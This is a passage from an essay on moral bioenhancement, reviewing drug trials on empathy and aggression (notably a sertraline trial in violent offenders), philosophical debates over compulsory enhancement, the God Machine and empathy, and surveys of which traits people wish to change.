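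Gabay and colleagues also gave psilocybin to 19 men, whose odds of refusing unfair offers were then about half what they were on a day without drugs. The odds fell even further for offers the men knew a computer had generated at random, when refusing would have punished nobody. The men seem to have become more willing to take the money in general, and not especially kinder to an unfair proposer. Expectation may have contributed to the results of both studies, because these men knew they had taken psilocybin, and all the men in the other study had used MDMA before and could probably recognise it.

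Some of the effects might last. Preller and Vollenweider mention interviews with 19 people a year after MDMA-assisted therapy for post-traumatic stress disorder, in which 12 said their relationships or social lives had improved. But the therapy itself may have contributed, and people who recover from trauma tend to get on better with their families whatever helped them recover.

Unlike MDMA, the common painkiller paracetamol may reduce empathy. Mischkowski, Crocker and Way (2016) gave students 1,000 mg or a placebo in two experiments and had them read about or witness other people's pain. Those on paracetamol rated the pain as less severe and felt less distressed by it. The researchers suggested that people partly rely on their own capacity for pain to imagine someone else's. In a later experiment, they found that paracetamol also reduced the pleasure people took in others' good fortune,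 which is harder to explain as a simple effect on pain. None of these experiments showed that people who take paracetamol treat anyone worse. Since all the results came from one research group, a large replication by another would be more informative than another experiment of the same kind.

### Testosterone, lithium and sertraline

People commonly associate testosterone with aggression, and that belief can itself affect how they behave. Eisenegger and colleagues (2010) gave women a small dose of testosterone or a placebo before an ultimatum game. Women who received testosterone made fairer offers than those who received the placebo, but women who believed they had received testosterone made less fair offers, whether or not they were right. Fairer offers don't necessarily show peacefulness, since a proposer may offer more to avoid a humiliating refusal. Still, the experiment counts against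 the idea that a little more testosterone makes people antisocial, and it shows why trials need a placebo that participants can't distinguish from the drug.

There is better evidence that lithium, a treatment for bipolar disorder, reduces actual violence. Sheard and colleagues (1976) gave lithium or a placebo to 66 young male prisoners with histories of impulsive aggression for up to three months, and those on lithium committed fewer violent breaches of prison rules. Prison staff could watch the men and make sure they took their pills, neither of which is easy outside prison. The researchers also could not tell from the number of infractions what the men had felt.

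The case for SSRIs began with evidence that people with lower serotonin function tend to be more aggressive. Siegel and Crockett cite a meta-analysis of 175 samples and more than 6,500 participants that found this link, but it is only a correlation, and the meta-analysis could not explain why results varied so much between studies. The Australian researchers then tried sertraline in a pilot study without a placebo group, *Reducing impulsivity in repeat violent offenders*. Of the 34 men who started, 20 finished three months of treatment. Their anger scores fell by 63% and their assault scores by 51%, and all 20 asked to stay on the drug.

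In the full trial, Butler and colleagues gave all the men sertraline for four weeks to find out who tolerated it, then assigned 319 to continue on 100 mg a day and 311 to switch to placebo. By 22 weeks, scores for anger, irritability and assault had fallen by about 25 points in both groups. On another scale, the expression of anger fell by 14 points on sertraline and 16.6 on placebo, and impulsiveness also fell by similar amounts in the two groups. Fewer than half the men completed these tests, so the figures are rough, but they show no sign that sertraline changed what the men felt. They also suggest that much of the improvement in the pilot would have happened without the drug.

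The main results come from court records, which the researchers had for every man, including those who had dropped out:

| Convicted offence | Sertraline | Placebo | Relative risk (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violence, within 12 months | 72 men (22.6%) | 70 men (22.5%) | 1.00 (0.75 to 1.34) |
| Domestic violence, within 12 months | 61 men (19.1%) | 77 men (24.8%) | 0.77 (0.57 to 1.04) |
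| Violence, within 24 months | 110 men (34.5%) | 104 men (33.4%) | 1.03 (0.83 to 1.28) |
| Domestic violence, within 24 months | 90 men (28.2%) | 111 men (35.7%) | 0.79 (0.63 to 0.99) |

A relative risk of 1 means that the two groups offended equally often. For violence in general, the trial found almost no difference at 12 months, although the confidence interval includes both a fall of a quarter and a rise of a third. For domestic violence, the men on sertraline offended about a fifth less often. That difference was not statistically significant at 12 months, the follow-up period the researchers had chosen beforehand. It became significant at 24 months, which they decided to examine only later.

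The University of Newcastle, where some of the researchers work, presented the trial as a possible new way to address domestic violence. This view has some support, because domestic violence was a planned outcome, the estimate barely changed between the first year and the second, and a drug could plausibly act mainly on the reactive aggression that often occurs at home. Sertraline reduced domestic offences by 30% among men who took most of their pills, compared with 9% among those who took the fewest. But this difference was not significant, and the interval for the main 24-month result extends to 0.99, where 1 would mean no effect.

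The domestic violence result is also harder to interpret because the definition included breaches of protective orders and damage to property. Only about half of the domestic offences also counted as violent. After two years, 21 fewer men on sertraline than on placebo had committed a domestic offence, but six more had committed any violent offence. Either the drug mostly prevented breaches and damage, or any reduction in violence at home coincided with more violence elsewhere, or the domestic result is partly due to chance. Victims would welcome fewer breaches, but that would not mean the drug had made the men less violent.

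Dropout was far heavier than the researchers had planned for, which may have hidden some effect of sertraline. Both groups also received support, including visits to nurses and psychologists, referrals for housing and work, and a 24-hour telephone line. Butler and colleagues think this support may have reduced offending in both groups, leaving less for the drug to prevent. Consistent with this, 32.9% of the men who started the first four weeks but never entered the main trial committed a violent offence within a year, well above the rate in either group. But those men had longer criminal records and were angrier to begin with, so the comparison is weak evidence of what the support achieved.

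### Why a drug rarely changes one drive alone

Drugs for other social drives are as hard to target as drugs against love, because the same brain chemicals serve many purposes. Doctors prescribe levodopa, which the body turns into dopamine, for the stiffness and slowness of Parkinson's disease. Crockett and colleagues gave 150 mg of levodopa or a placebo to a second group of 86 volunteers in their experiment with electric shocks. On placebo, people again gave up more money to spare the stranger than to spare themselves. Levodopa was not designed to affect generosity, but it removed this preference, and the stranger received about ten more shocks over the session. The effect was weaker than citalopram's.

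Social drives also depend on each other and on nonsocial motives. Someone who becomes more afraid of bad outcomes will probably be more careful with other people and with herself, as the volunteers on citalopram were. Feeling warmer toward everyone may also make a person less inclined to punish those who deserve it. To change only compassion, a drug would have to target whatever distinguishes concern for others from the other functions of the same circuits, and researchers have not found a chemical that does so. Some patients on SSRIs report emotional blunting, which is a similar problem.

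A drug's effect can also depend on a person's history. *Oxytocin has opposite effects on men's generosity depending on their childhood experiences* (Dolan, 2026) describes an experiment in which oxytocin increased donations among people who had suffered more adversity as children and decreased them among others. If this result holds up, oxytocin's average effect on generosity could be close to zero even if it changed nearly everyone, and a doctor would need to know a good deal about a patient to predict whether it would make him more or less generous.

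A drug may change conduct without changing the drive it was meant to target. In the sertraline trial, 36.8% of the men on the drug reported drinking alcohol at 22 weeks, against 48.5% on placebo, though fewer than half of the men answered. Butler and colleagues want future research to examine whether less drinking or drug use explains the fall in domestic offences. If so, sertraline may have reduced these offences without making any of the men less aggressive, and it might not help violent men who never drank.

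## Would more empathy or less aggression make people morally better?

If sertraline had made violent men less aggressive and done nothing else, most people would probably have called the change a moral improvement. Philosophers find it hard to say when less aggression or more empathy makes someone morally better, because anger sometimes protects people and empathy sometimes makes them unfair. They also disagree about whether people should be free to refuse a drug that worked.

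### Smith's pill

Douglas avoids choosing between moral theories by focusing on what he calls "counter-moral emotions", such as racial aversion and the impulse to violence. These are plainly bad motives themselves, or they interfere with good ones, whether good motives consist of correct reasoning, feelings such as sympathy, or a mixture. A man with an aversion to another race may misjudge a dispute without noticing his bias, and may feel too little sympathy for one of the people in it. Impulsive anger can also impair reasoning and suppress sympathy.

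His argument for letting Smith take the pill goes roughly like this:

1. Some emotions obstruct good motives, or are bad motives, according to every plausible moral theory.
2. We can reasonably expect that weakening such an emotion would improve some people's motives as a whole.
3. A person has a moral reason to improve his motives.
4. If he chooses freely and for good reasons, and the pill has no side effects, nothing outweighs that reason.
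5. So it is probably permissible for him to take the pill.

A strict follower of Kant might reject the first step, arguing that only the will can be good or bad and that the will works through reasoning. Douglas answers that emotions can still corrupt reasoning, so a person might reason correctly only once those emotions are weaker. *A Kantian ethics approach to moral bioenhancement* makes a similar point on Kant's behalf. Douglas admits that he can't adequately answer a stricter view, which counts reasoning as good only if emotion could never have disturbed it. But that view implies that a man who trained himself to control his racial aversion would not have improved his motives at all, which few people would accept.

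Douglas argues that a motive can be better than the motive that led someone to acquire it. In his example, a neo-Nazi goes to an anti-Semitic rally out of racist motives. The behaviour of the other protesters sickens him, the conduct of the horrified Jewish onlookers impresses him, and he leaves with much less hatred.

For the third step, Douglas compares Smith with Jones, who weakens the same emotions by reflecting on them and working to overcome them. If Jones has a reason to do this, it is presumably that her motives will improve or that she will treat other people better, and Smith has the same reason.

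The fourth step needs the most defense. Michael Sandel objects that enhancement expresses an unwillingness to accept what we are given. Douglas replies that people shouldn't accept their own bad motives. Others object that biomedical methods are unnatural, but if that only means unfamiliar or artificial, it doesn't make them wrong. Most medicine is artificial, and so is moral education, in the sense that people do it deliberately.

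A more interesting worry is that improving some people's motives could lead others to cheat. Douglas imagines two fishermen, Jack and Jim, who agree to limit their catch. Jim is selfish, and he can see Jack's motives but not his catch. If Jack's motives will lead him to overfish, Jim gets a payoff of 5 from keeping to the limit and 1 from overfishing, so he keeps to it. If Jack is sure to keep his word, Jim gets 10 from keeping to the limit and 11 from overfishing, so he overfishes. Jack's better motives therefore make Jim behave worse. In a second case, selfish Sam gets 5 from overfishing and 1 from restraint if Sally overfishes, but 9 from overfishing and 10 from restraint if she keeps to the limit, so her better motives make him behave better. Douglas concludes that moral enhancement probably wouldn't increase cheating overall, but he doesn't show which kind of case is more common, so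 it would be safer to treat the overall effect as unknown.

Much of the fourth step is true by stipulation, so the argument shows only that improving one's motives with a pill isn't wrong in itself. Douglas doesn't claim it shows that any existing drug would be a good choice.

Harris doubts that a pill would work on prejudice. In *Moral Enhancement and Freedom* he argues that racial aversion is unlike a fear of spiders, because it usually depends on false beliefs that education can correct. He points out that education, public disapproval and legislation have already reduced racism dramatically. Douglas replied in *Moral Enhancement via Direct Emotion Modulation*, where he defended changing such emotions directly. Persson and Savulescu take a middle position. They think education helps, but that a person can know racism is false and still have xenophobic reactions. This seems right, since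 people who have given up a prejudice often report that they still have such reactions.

### The growing power to do harm

Smith can choose whether to take his pill. Persson and Savulescu, however, think a safe and effective moral enhancement should be compulsory, because they worry about the harm a few people could do to everyone else.

Persson and Savulescu start from the claim that it is much easier to do great harm than great good. Most drivers could kill several people today by steering into a crowd, but few ever get the chance to save as many. Harris calls the claim manifestly absurd. He cites a passenger who helped to overpower a bomber on a flight carrying 290 people in 2009, and the vaccination campaign that eradicated smallpox. Persson and Savulescu reply that a killer, unlike a rescuer, doesn't have to wait until other people are in danger. They add that the World Health Organization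 needed ten years to eradicate smallpox, and that someone who released the virus in every major airport could start a global epidemic much faster. They compare life to a house of cards, which falls if anyone removes a single card.

Harris's examples show that people can sometimes save many lives quickly, which Persson and Savulescu never denied. Persson and Savulescu seem to be right that ordinary people have more opportunities to kill many people than to save many.

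Persson and Savulescu also argue that science keeps putting more destructive weapons within reach of small groups and individuals. Even if only a tiny fraction of people would want to use them, a population of billions will include some. At worst, one of them could cause what Persson and Savulescu call Ultimate Harm, making worthwhile life on this planet impossible forever. No one could do an equally large good, because no one can guarantee that worthwhile life will continue forever. They think moral education has improved people very little since Confucius and Socrates, so they want research into biomedical methods as well.

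Such methods could work only if moral dispositions have some biological basis. Persson and Savulescu identify altruism and a sense of justice as the two core dispositions and argue that both evolved. They cite evidence that identical twins tend to be strikingly alike in both, and that women on average seem to have more empathy than men and commit far fewer murders. They suggest making men in general more like the men who resemble women in these respects.

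This evidence is suggestive, but it supports less than Persson and Savulescu need. Parents and teachers treat boys and girls differently, so an average difference between the sexes could be partly cultural. Even a strongly inherited trait may depend on so many genes and brain systems that no drug could raise it safely. Persson and Savulescu conceded in 2008 that biomedical treatment of these dispositions was possible "only to a very small extent". They also quote a figure from Steven Pinker that weakens their complaint about education. If the wars of the twentieth century had killed the same proportion of people as wars in a typical tribal society, two billion people would have died instead of 100 million. People therefore became much less likely to die violently without the help of a drug. Persson and Savulescu answer that with modern weapons a single outbreak of violence could end all life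 on Earth.

They argue that safe moral enhancements should be obligatory "like education or fluoride in the water", because the people who most need them are the least likely to want them (quoted in Specker, Focquaert and colleagues, 2014, *The ethical desirability of moral bioenhancement*).

Harris objects that if one malevolent person is enough to destroy the world, a treatment that only reduces malevolence won't make the world safe. He adds that it won't prevent disasters caused by stupidity or carelessness, or protect people from asteroids and new diseases. He would rather improve people's intelligence and speed up science. Persson and Savulescu reply that they consider moral enhancement necessary but not sufficient, and that people can pursue both approaches.

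A treatment that halved the number of would-be mass murderers would certainly be valuable. But the case for giving it to billions of people against their will depends on how much it would reduce the risk, which nobody can estimate, and on whether the most dangerous people would take it. Most of the men in the sertraline trial dropped out, although they had agreed to take part. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, critics say that enforcing such a programme would require the draconian social control that moral enhancement was supposed to make unnecessary. The bioethicist John Shook also objects that countries would wait for worse-behaved countries to go first.

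### The freedom to fall

Harris's best-known objection comes from *Paradise Lost*, in which Milton's God says he made man "sufficient to have stood, though free to fall". Harris takes this to mean that people can be good only if they could have chosen to be bad. He writes in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom* that "there is no virtue in doing what you must", and adds that he wouldn't wish to sacrifice freedom for survival.

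Persson and Savulescu answer that moral enhancement need not take away our freedom, whichever view of free will is right. If our choices can be free even though earlier causes fully determine them, then a moral enhancement would just cause us to do what we think is good more often. This is already how very virtuous people act, and nobody says that they lack freedom. If we are free only because nothing fully determines our choices, then no drug could fully determine them either, and our freedom would limit the drug's effect.

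The first half of this reply is persuasive. A kind man may find it psychologically impossible to torture a cat, and that doesn't make him a robot. The second half is weaker because it assumes the drug would leave this freedom intact. If freedom depends on some looseness in how the brain makes decisions, a drug might remove that looseness.

Douglas also answers that the mostly unconscious mechanisms behind impulsive aggression are not part of a person's true self, so a pill that suppresses them makes Smith freer to act on his good motives. Like the defence of Bonnie's drug, this assumes that the true self is the part a person endorses on reflection. Smith does reject his violent impulses, so the assumption is less of a problem for him than it would be for someone who took the drug on a judge's orders.

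Harris's phrase can also mean either the freedom to have bad motives or the freedom to act on them. *Moral Bio-enhancement, Freedom, Value and the Parity Principle* points out that a treatment that took away only the freedom to act on bad motives wouldn't count as a moral enhancement by Douglas's definition.

Savulescu and Persson imagined an extreme version of such a treatment in 2012. Their God Machine is a supercomputer that monitors everyone's thoughts and can change them within nanoseconds without anyone noticing. If someone is about to decide to commit murder, torture or rape, the machine makes him change his mind or forget the idea. It doesn't prevent petty theft or tax evasion, because interfering with freedom is bad in itself and only preventing something worse could justify it.

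In *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason*, Persson and Savulescu (2016) defend the machine with an example based on a paper by Frankfurt. A woman has a device in her brain that would force her to decide rightly if she were about to decide wrongly. She weighs the reasons and decides rightly by herself, so the device never switches on. She seems to deserve full praise, although she couldn't have decided otherwise. Harris compares her to someone in a room who doesn't know that the door is locked, and says that this person isn't free to leave. Persson and Savulescu agree, but add that he stays freely if he stays because he wants to.

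This is a good defence of people who would never have tried to do anything terrible, but it doesn't cover the man whose mind the machine changes. *Objections to the God Machine Thought Experiment* argues that people in such a world seem unable to give themselves or each other deserved praise for not committing atrocities. Because the machine works unnoticed, a man who put down a knife couldn't tell whether he had changed his own mind or the machine had changed it for him.

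Harris calls the machine horrific and compares accepting it to selling oneself into slavery. He also objects that it would stop people from learning from their moral mistakes. Persson and Savulescu reply that people could still learn from smaller wrongs. They cite Dostoevsky's Ivan Karamazov, who asks why anyone should have to know good and evil when gaining that knowledge requires a child's torture. They think the value of a torturer's freedom is negligible compared with the harm to his victim.

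Persson and Savulescu are right about the torturer. But Robert Sparrow has a different objection, which holds even if the machine never makes a mistake. *Better living through chemistry* uses Philip Pettit's idea of freedom as non-domination, according to which a person is unfree if someone else has unchecked power over him, even if that power goes unused. By this standard the machine makes everyone unfree, including people who never have a violent thought. Harris likewise asks who would regulate it. Persson and Savulescu suggest that an elected assembly could review its rules, but the ban on killing and torturing innocent people would be permanent. If members were about to vote to lift the ban, the machine would change their minds too. That exception strengthens Sparrow's objection, because citizens would be living under a power that they could never fully take back.

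The two sides agree more than their tone suggests. In *Moral Blindness*, Harris (2016) asks whether anything deserves to be called moral enhancement if it denies people the chance to choose autonomously to try to be good. Persson and Savulescu don't call the device in the woman's brain a moral enhancement either, because it doesn't give her better motives. So the objections to the God Machine don't apply to Smith, who chooses his pill and keeps making his own decisions. They matter more for compulsory treatment. Preventing murder might justify interfering with murderers at the moment they decide to kill, but a compulsory drug would also change everyone else's feelings.

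### The case against empathy

Critics of moral enhancement often grant that more empathy would be good but worry about how people would get it. In his 2016 book *Against Empathy*, the psychologist Paul Bloom argues instead that people would on balance be better off without empathy. By empathy he means only sharing other people's feelings, not compassion.

Bloom calls empathy "a spotlight focusing on certain people in the here and now". People empathise most easily with those who are near them and like them, so empathy encourages favouritism and racism. It makes people respond to visible suffering and overlook later consequences. Nobody can feel the pain of a thousand strangers at once, so one child with a name and a face may get more help than a thousand others. Empathy can also lead to violence, when sympathy for a victim makes people want to attack whoever hurt her.

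An experiment published in 1995 by Daniel Batson and colleagues shows how this can happen. Participants heard an interview with Sheri Summers, a ten-year-old with a fatal illness who was on a waiting list for treatment. They could move her ahead of children who had a stronger claim. Of the participants told to imagine how she felt, 73% moved her, compared with 33% of those told to listen objectively. In a companion experiment, people who favoured someone they empathised with agreed with the other participants that doing so was less fair and less moral.

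The second result is especially relevant to changing a drive. Empathy made these people do something they themselves considered unfair, so they could have wanted less of it based on their own values. But the experiment is a limited guide to what a drug would do, because the researchers directed people's attention to one child and told them to imagine only her. Someone with more empathy in general might also have thought about the children she would move ahead of on the list.

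That is close to the defence of empathy in Persson and Savulescu (2017), *The Moral Importance of Reflective Empathy*. They accept almost all of Bloom's complaints about spontaneous empathy, but they define empathy as imagining what it is like to be another person and to feel what she feels. When a man hits his thumb with a hammer, an onlooker who empathises imagines the pain without feeling it in her own thumb, and people can imagine things on purpose.

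Their simplest example involves only one person. If you learn that you will be in acute pain this evening, you picture it at once and look for a way out, but if the pain is due next year, you hardly picture it at all. You can reason that next year's pain will be just as bad when it comes and make yourself imagine it vividly, and then you will probably do more to avoid it. The same method works with other people. Someone who feels disgust at a dirty or disfigured stranger can realise that his appearance doesn't make his suffering matter less, and then try to imagine that suffering. When she thinks about a famine, she can imagine the suffering of any one victim and remind herself that each of the others suffers as much.

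Persson and Savulescu call this "motivational bootstrapping". A little spontaneous concern makes a person willing to reflect, and reflection leads her to imagine more and so to care more. They expect that she will still care less about distant strangers than she thinks she should.

Bloom would keep compassion, which he thinks has fewer of these faults. He notes that it sounds odd to say you empathise with millions of malaria victims but normal to say you feel compassion for them. Persson and Savulescu reply that people feel more compassion for friends than for strangers, and more for one identifiable person than for a crowd, so compassion has the same biases. Västfjäll, Erlandsson and colleagues (2017), in *Empathy and its discontents*, also think the evidence should make us equally dissatisfied with empathy and compassion.

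Persson and Savulescu think compassion has the same biases as empathy because it gets its motivating force from empathy. Another possible explanation is that both depend on attention, and people pay more attention to someone they can see. If compassion depends on empathy, a drug that removed empathy might leave people indifferent to everyone, including their own future selves. Otherwise, the drug might remove the distress but leave the concern.

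Cases in which people help without empathising don't settle whether concern for others depends on empathy. A man may pull a pedestrian out of the path of a bus before he has time to empathise. Persson and Savulescu suggest that he acts from a habit he formed by empathising with people in the past. They might say the same of a parent who calmly holds a child still for a vaccination. To test this idea, researchers would need to find people who had never felt empathy and see whether they could still care about others. Psychopaths seem to support Persson and Savulescu, since they tend to lack both empathy and concern for others. But they also tend to be impulsive and careless about their own future, so their lack of empathy may not be why they behave badly.

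In practice, Persson and Savulescu's disagreement with Bloom is fairly small. They concede that too much empathy can exhaust people, and that a doctor absorbed in imagining her patients' suffering may be less able to treat them. Bloom says that if he could design a child, he would hesitate to leave empathy out but would make sure that rational deliberation could shape and override it, which is very nearly what Persson and Savulescu want.

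Neither view supports a pill that simply increased everyone's spontaneous empathy. Specker and colleagues cite the philosopher Karim Jebari, who warns that more empathy may make people more partial, and Nicholas Agar, who expects it would make them more willing to let strangers suffer to spare their own family a smaller harm. In some oxytocin experiments, people came to like their own group more, which is consistent with these concerns. Persson and Savulescu would still welcome a drug that strengthened empathy if it did more good than harm, but they say people would need to use reflection to direct that empathy.

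### What anger is for

Jesse Prinz, another critic of empathy, would rely on anger and guilt instead. He thinks people should learn to feel outrage at types of action, such as stealing and torture, and avoid thinking about particular victims, because focusing on individuals introduces bias. Persson and Savulescu object that children can learn to be outraged by almost anything, including work on Sundays and consensual gay sex. To explain why these aren't wrong, an adult has to point out that they harm nobody, which requires thinking about possible victims. Persson and Savulescu also note that nobody is to blame for an earthquake, so people moved only by outrage would have no reason to help the survivors.

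Still, Prinz is right that anger has moral uses. Douglas's bystander needs some aggression to stop an attack in the street. Sarah Chan and Harris describe passengers who overpower a hijacker, and suggest that a drug making them averse to inflicting direct harm might have kept them in their seats. Anger also moves people to punish cheats, which usually takes time or money or puts them at risk. A calm person may decide that it isn't worth the trouble, and cheats would then have less to fear. Persson and Savulescu accept that anger may be necessary to make offenders change their ways, as long as it is proportionate to the offence and directed at the right person.

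Drawing on P. F. Strawson's essay "Freedom and Resentment", Harris argues that we would seem to be missing something essential to morality if we felt no strong aversion to someone who deliberately tortured a person we love. He therefore doubts that any drug could remove the bad aversions and leave the good ones. He calls this a "baby and bathwater" problem and says he would welcome a drug that solved it.

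Anger is also often misplaced. People get angry with opponents who beat them fairly, or with someone who hurt them by accident or to prevent a much greater harm. According to Persson and Savulescu, people who imagine only the victim's pain get angrier, while those who also imagine what it was like to be the person who caused it tend to calm down. So whether a drug that raised empathy also reduced aggression would depend on whom people empathised with.

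Whether dampening all of a person's anger equally would help depends on what he gets angry about. Suppose a man loses his temper twenty times a year, nineteen times with his family and once with someone attacking a stranger. A drug that halved his anger every time would probably improve his motives taken together, which is Douglas's test. But if a woman rarely gets angry except when her employer cheats her colleagues, the same drug would worsen her motives and mainly benefit her employer. The case for dampening is therefore strongest for people with a long record of violence and weak for the population as a whole.

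Control by context would be better for both of them. Guy Kahane and Savulescu say that examples like the hijacking support more finely tuned enhancement, which would act in some contexts and not in others. But no chemical can distinguish a hijacker from a man who has jumped a queue. Someone has to judge the situation, and the most a drug could do is make that judgement easier. A drug that gave someone a few more seconds before he acted might be more useful than one that weakened his anger, because he could use the time to see who was attacking whom, though hijackings sometimes don't allow that delay. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the more general point that every intervention that makes people morally better in one context risks disabling them in another.

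### From imagined pills to aids for learning

In 2014 Specker and colleagues reviewed 85 articles on moral bioenhancement and sorted the arguments into six groups: whether people need it, whether anyone could agree on what it should involve, whether it is feasible, whether the means matter, what it would do to freedom and identity, and how it would affect society. Both sides often cite the same consideration. For example, some authors cite the failures of moral education as a reason to use biomedical methods, while others cite its successes as a reason to do without them.

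The reviewers thought many authors greatly overestimated what science could do, paid remarkably little attention to side effects, and switched between discussing treatments for disorders such as psychopathy and ways to improve everyone. They wanted a more focused debate about realistic treatments for people with pathological moral deficits.

That advice had a limited effect. *Discussions on Human Enhancement Meet Science*, a more recent study of citations in seven leading bioethics journals, found that none of the most prominent papers on enhancement dealt with existing technologies. Basic disagreements also persisted. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry, revised in November 2025, still reported that there was no agreed standard of normal moral functioning against which to measure improvement. Cherry and Fan (2026), in *Human Enhancement, Bioethics, and Moral Diversity*, describe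 a field in which some consider enhancement a violation of human dignity and others think it may be a duty.

Part of the debate has become more practical. In *Moral enhancement and cheapened achievement*, Gordon, Cheung and colleagues (2025) discuss drugs that would help a person to learn, such as a psychedelic taken as part of moral education. They respond to the complaint that a drug makes whatever it helps people achieve less valuable, as taking a helicopter would make reaching the top of a mountain less of an achievement. They think the complaint has some force against a pill that made someone good by itself, but much less when the drug only assists and the person still has to do most of the work. *Psychedelics as moral bioenhancers* sets out a plan for reviewing the arguments for and against using psychedelics in this way.

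Other people might not care how hard Smith worked to change. His wife is no worse off if he found it easy to stop hitting her. The better reason to prefer drugs that assist learning is that they leave more room for the person's own judgement, which seems necessary to guide both anger and empathy.

### Who judges the improvement?

Smith has to rely on his current values to decide whether the pill will improve him. If those values are wrong, he may choose the wrong pill. Harris raises a version of this problem. If being good partly consists in having the right feelings, he asks, how can we know that our feelings are right? He answers that we will always need moral reasoning to check them.

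Asking Smith afterwards doesn't help much, since he may not miss a feeling he has lost, just as someone whose love has gone may not miss it. The problem gets worse if someone else designed the pill. Agar thinks a morally enhanced person will probably be less sensitive to whatever moral reasons the enhancer rejected.

Douglas's neo-Nazi shows that a person's approval, whether before or after a change in feelings, is weak evidence that the change made them morally better. Before the rally he would have rejected the change, so if people should change only in ways they approve of beforehand, he should have stayed a Nazi. Afterwards he was presumably glad of it, but if later approval were enough, it would justify almost any pill that made people pleased with the result. We think he improved because we judge him by our own values, which he would once have called corrupt.

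One response is to change only what nearly everyone agrees is bad. Douglas takes this approach to counter-moral emotions, and the philosopher David DeGrazia recommends making only improvements on which reasonable moral views agree. That works for impulsive violence, but Forsberg and Douglas admit it is unclear how far such proposals can go beyond agreement on the worst moral failures. Agreement can also be mistaken. Fifty years ago, the motives nearly everyone condemned might well have included a man's desire for other men.

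Persson and Savulescu's bootstrapping is more promising. A person who already cares about suffering can notice that she cares less when the sufferer is dirty or foreign, decide that these aren't good reasons, and correct herself. She uses some of her values to criticise her other values, so she doesn't need a neutral position outside them all. The participants in Batson's experiment who thought their own favouritism unfair had taken the first step. But the method can't help someone who has no concern for others, and it may mislead someone who is most confident in her bad values.

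Parents and teachers face the same circularity, since they also pass on values that they can't justify without relying on those values. Mark Walker, who has proposed selecting embryos for virtue, argues that if doing so is wrong, then so is much of moral education. Sparrow disagrees because he thinks a teacher and a pupil are moral equals, whereas someone who alters another person's biology treats that person as an object. The difference is real, though it depends on the teacher. A pupil can argue back and sometimes persuade the teacher, but arguing doesn't change the effect of a dose of citalopram.

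This is a reason to make such changes slowly and reversibly, and to be suspicious of any that would stop people from correcting them later, as the God Machine's permanent list would. If Smith's pill wore off after a month, he could remember how he had treated people while taking it, ask them what they thought, and then decide whether to take another. He would still judge by the values he had that day, but he would know more than when he first took it.

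## Which of their own traits do people say they would change?

Smith would use his pill to improve his moral motives. When researchers ask people which of their own traits they would change, few put moral improvement first, and few say they would take a pill to become kinder. The people in these studies judge themselves, as Bonnie and Smith did, but nearly all of the pills they are asked about are hypothetical.

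### Pills for nineteen traits

In *Preferences for Enhancement Pharmaceuticals*, Riis, Simmons and Goodwin (2008) asked healthy young people whether they would take drugs to improve 19 of their own traits, and how fundamental each trait was to identity. Participants rated reflexes, rote memory and wakefulness the least fundamental, and self-confidence, empathy and kindness the most, according to the ordered list in Mind Hacks' *Fearing pharmaceutical modifications* (2008).

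Participants in one study were much more reluctant to enhance traits they considered fundamental than other traits. *Putting a Price on Empathy* (Carter, 2015) reports that only 9% were willing to enhance their kindness and 13% their empathy, the lowest figures in the study. The figure for social comfort, the tendency to feel at ease when meeting new people, was 26%.

People mentioned authenticity most often as a concern. However, how morally acceptable they found an enhancement strongly predicted whether they wanted it to be legal, but not whether they would take it, so someone could refuse a kindness pill without objecting to others taking one.

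Strohminger and Nichols (2014) also found that people treat moral traits as more essential to identity than any other part of the mind, including memory. This doesn't fully explain why anyone would refuse to become kinder, because someone could believe that losing their kindness would make them a different person and still want to be a little kinder.

Riis and colleagues tested the effect of identity more directly by varying the taglines in drug advertisements. Some taglines presented a drug as enhancing a person's fundamental self, and others as enabling it. The enabling taglines increased people's interest in a drug for a fundamental trait and removed their preference for drugs that acted on less fundamental ones. The researchers cited a real example from the website for the antidepressant Paxil, "Paxil gets you back to being you".

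Carter notes that the fundamental trait in this experiment was social comfort, which people were already about three times as willing to enhance as kindness. A shy man can easily believe that he is outgoing underneath and that his nerves hold him back. A mother who snaps at her children only when she is exhausted might likewise believe that she is kind underneath, but the experiment didn't test whether people think about kindness this way.

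Later studies of wording give the finding partial support. For *Human Enhancement Technologies*, Immordino, Macis and colleagues surveyed a nationally representative sample of 5,556 Americans. About 53% said they would adopt the enhancement technology described to them. Calling it enhancing instead of restorative lowered that figure by about five percentage points, as much as severe side effects did. But in *Attitudes Toward Cognitive Enhancement*, Conrad, Humphries and Chatterjee (2019) found that comparing a cognitive enhancer to fuel instead of a steroid made people more accepting of others using it, but didn't change their attitude to using it themselves. Neither study repeated the original experiment, since the technologies and wording were different.

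The University of Cincinnati's *UC Research Shows a 'Double Standard' in Use of Performance-Enhancing Products* (2014) reports a researcher's suggestion that marketers use the result by describing such products as revealing people's true abilities. If this description can ease someone's worry about authenticity without any change to the drug, the worry may be less settled than it sounds at first.

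Carter uses the low figures for kindness and empathy to argue against paying people to take moral enhancers. The philosopher Vojin Rakić had proposed tax reductions, schooling allowances and retirement benefits for volunteers. Carter thinks people would respond with indifference or outrage, because they consider these traits priceless and dislike seeing a price put on them. But nobody in the survey had turned down money. People are often outraged at selling something sacred, such as a friendship, but a volunteer who accepted a tax reduction would give up none of her kindness, and she might think of the payment as something like a scholarship.

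### What people would rather change

Psychologists often describe personality by five broad traits, the Big Five: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, emotional stability and openness. In surveys that don't ask about drugs, between about 85 and 95% of people say on standard rating scales that they would like to increase each trait, Hudson and colleagues (2018) report. This seems at first to show that nearly everyone wants to be nicer, since agreeableness, the trait closest to kindness, includes warmth, cooperation and concern for others.

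According to W. W. Norton's *Personality Change*, a survey by Hudson and Roberts found that neuroticism, the opposite of emotional stability, was the trait most people wanted to change, and that fewer wanted to change their agreeableness. The differences between traits become much larger when people have to choose.

In a 2020 study, *Do People Want to Be More Moral?*, Jessie Sun and Geoffrey Goodwin asked 800 people to rate their personalities and say how much they wanted to change each trait. They also questioned 958 people who knew the participants well. Participants had less desire to change morally relevant traits, such as honesty, compassion and fairness, than traits such as anxiety and sociability. Reynolds (2020), in *When deciding how to improve our personalities, moral character is not a priority*, reports that in one of the two groups of participants, 48% put becoming less anxious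 among their top three goals and 44% put becoming less depressed. Only 9% included becoming more compassionate, and 3% becoming more moral in general.

Participants did want to be less angry. Anger is a social drive, and reducing it could greatly benefit other people, but here it appeared alongside anxiety and depression as one of the negative emotions that people wanted to be rid of. A man may want to lose his temper less often because anger is unpleasant, without thinking much about his family. Douglas would probably still count the result as a moral enhancement, because his definition concerns the motives a person ends up with.

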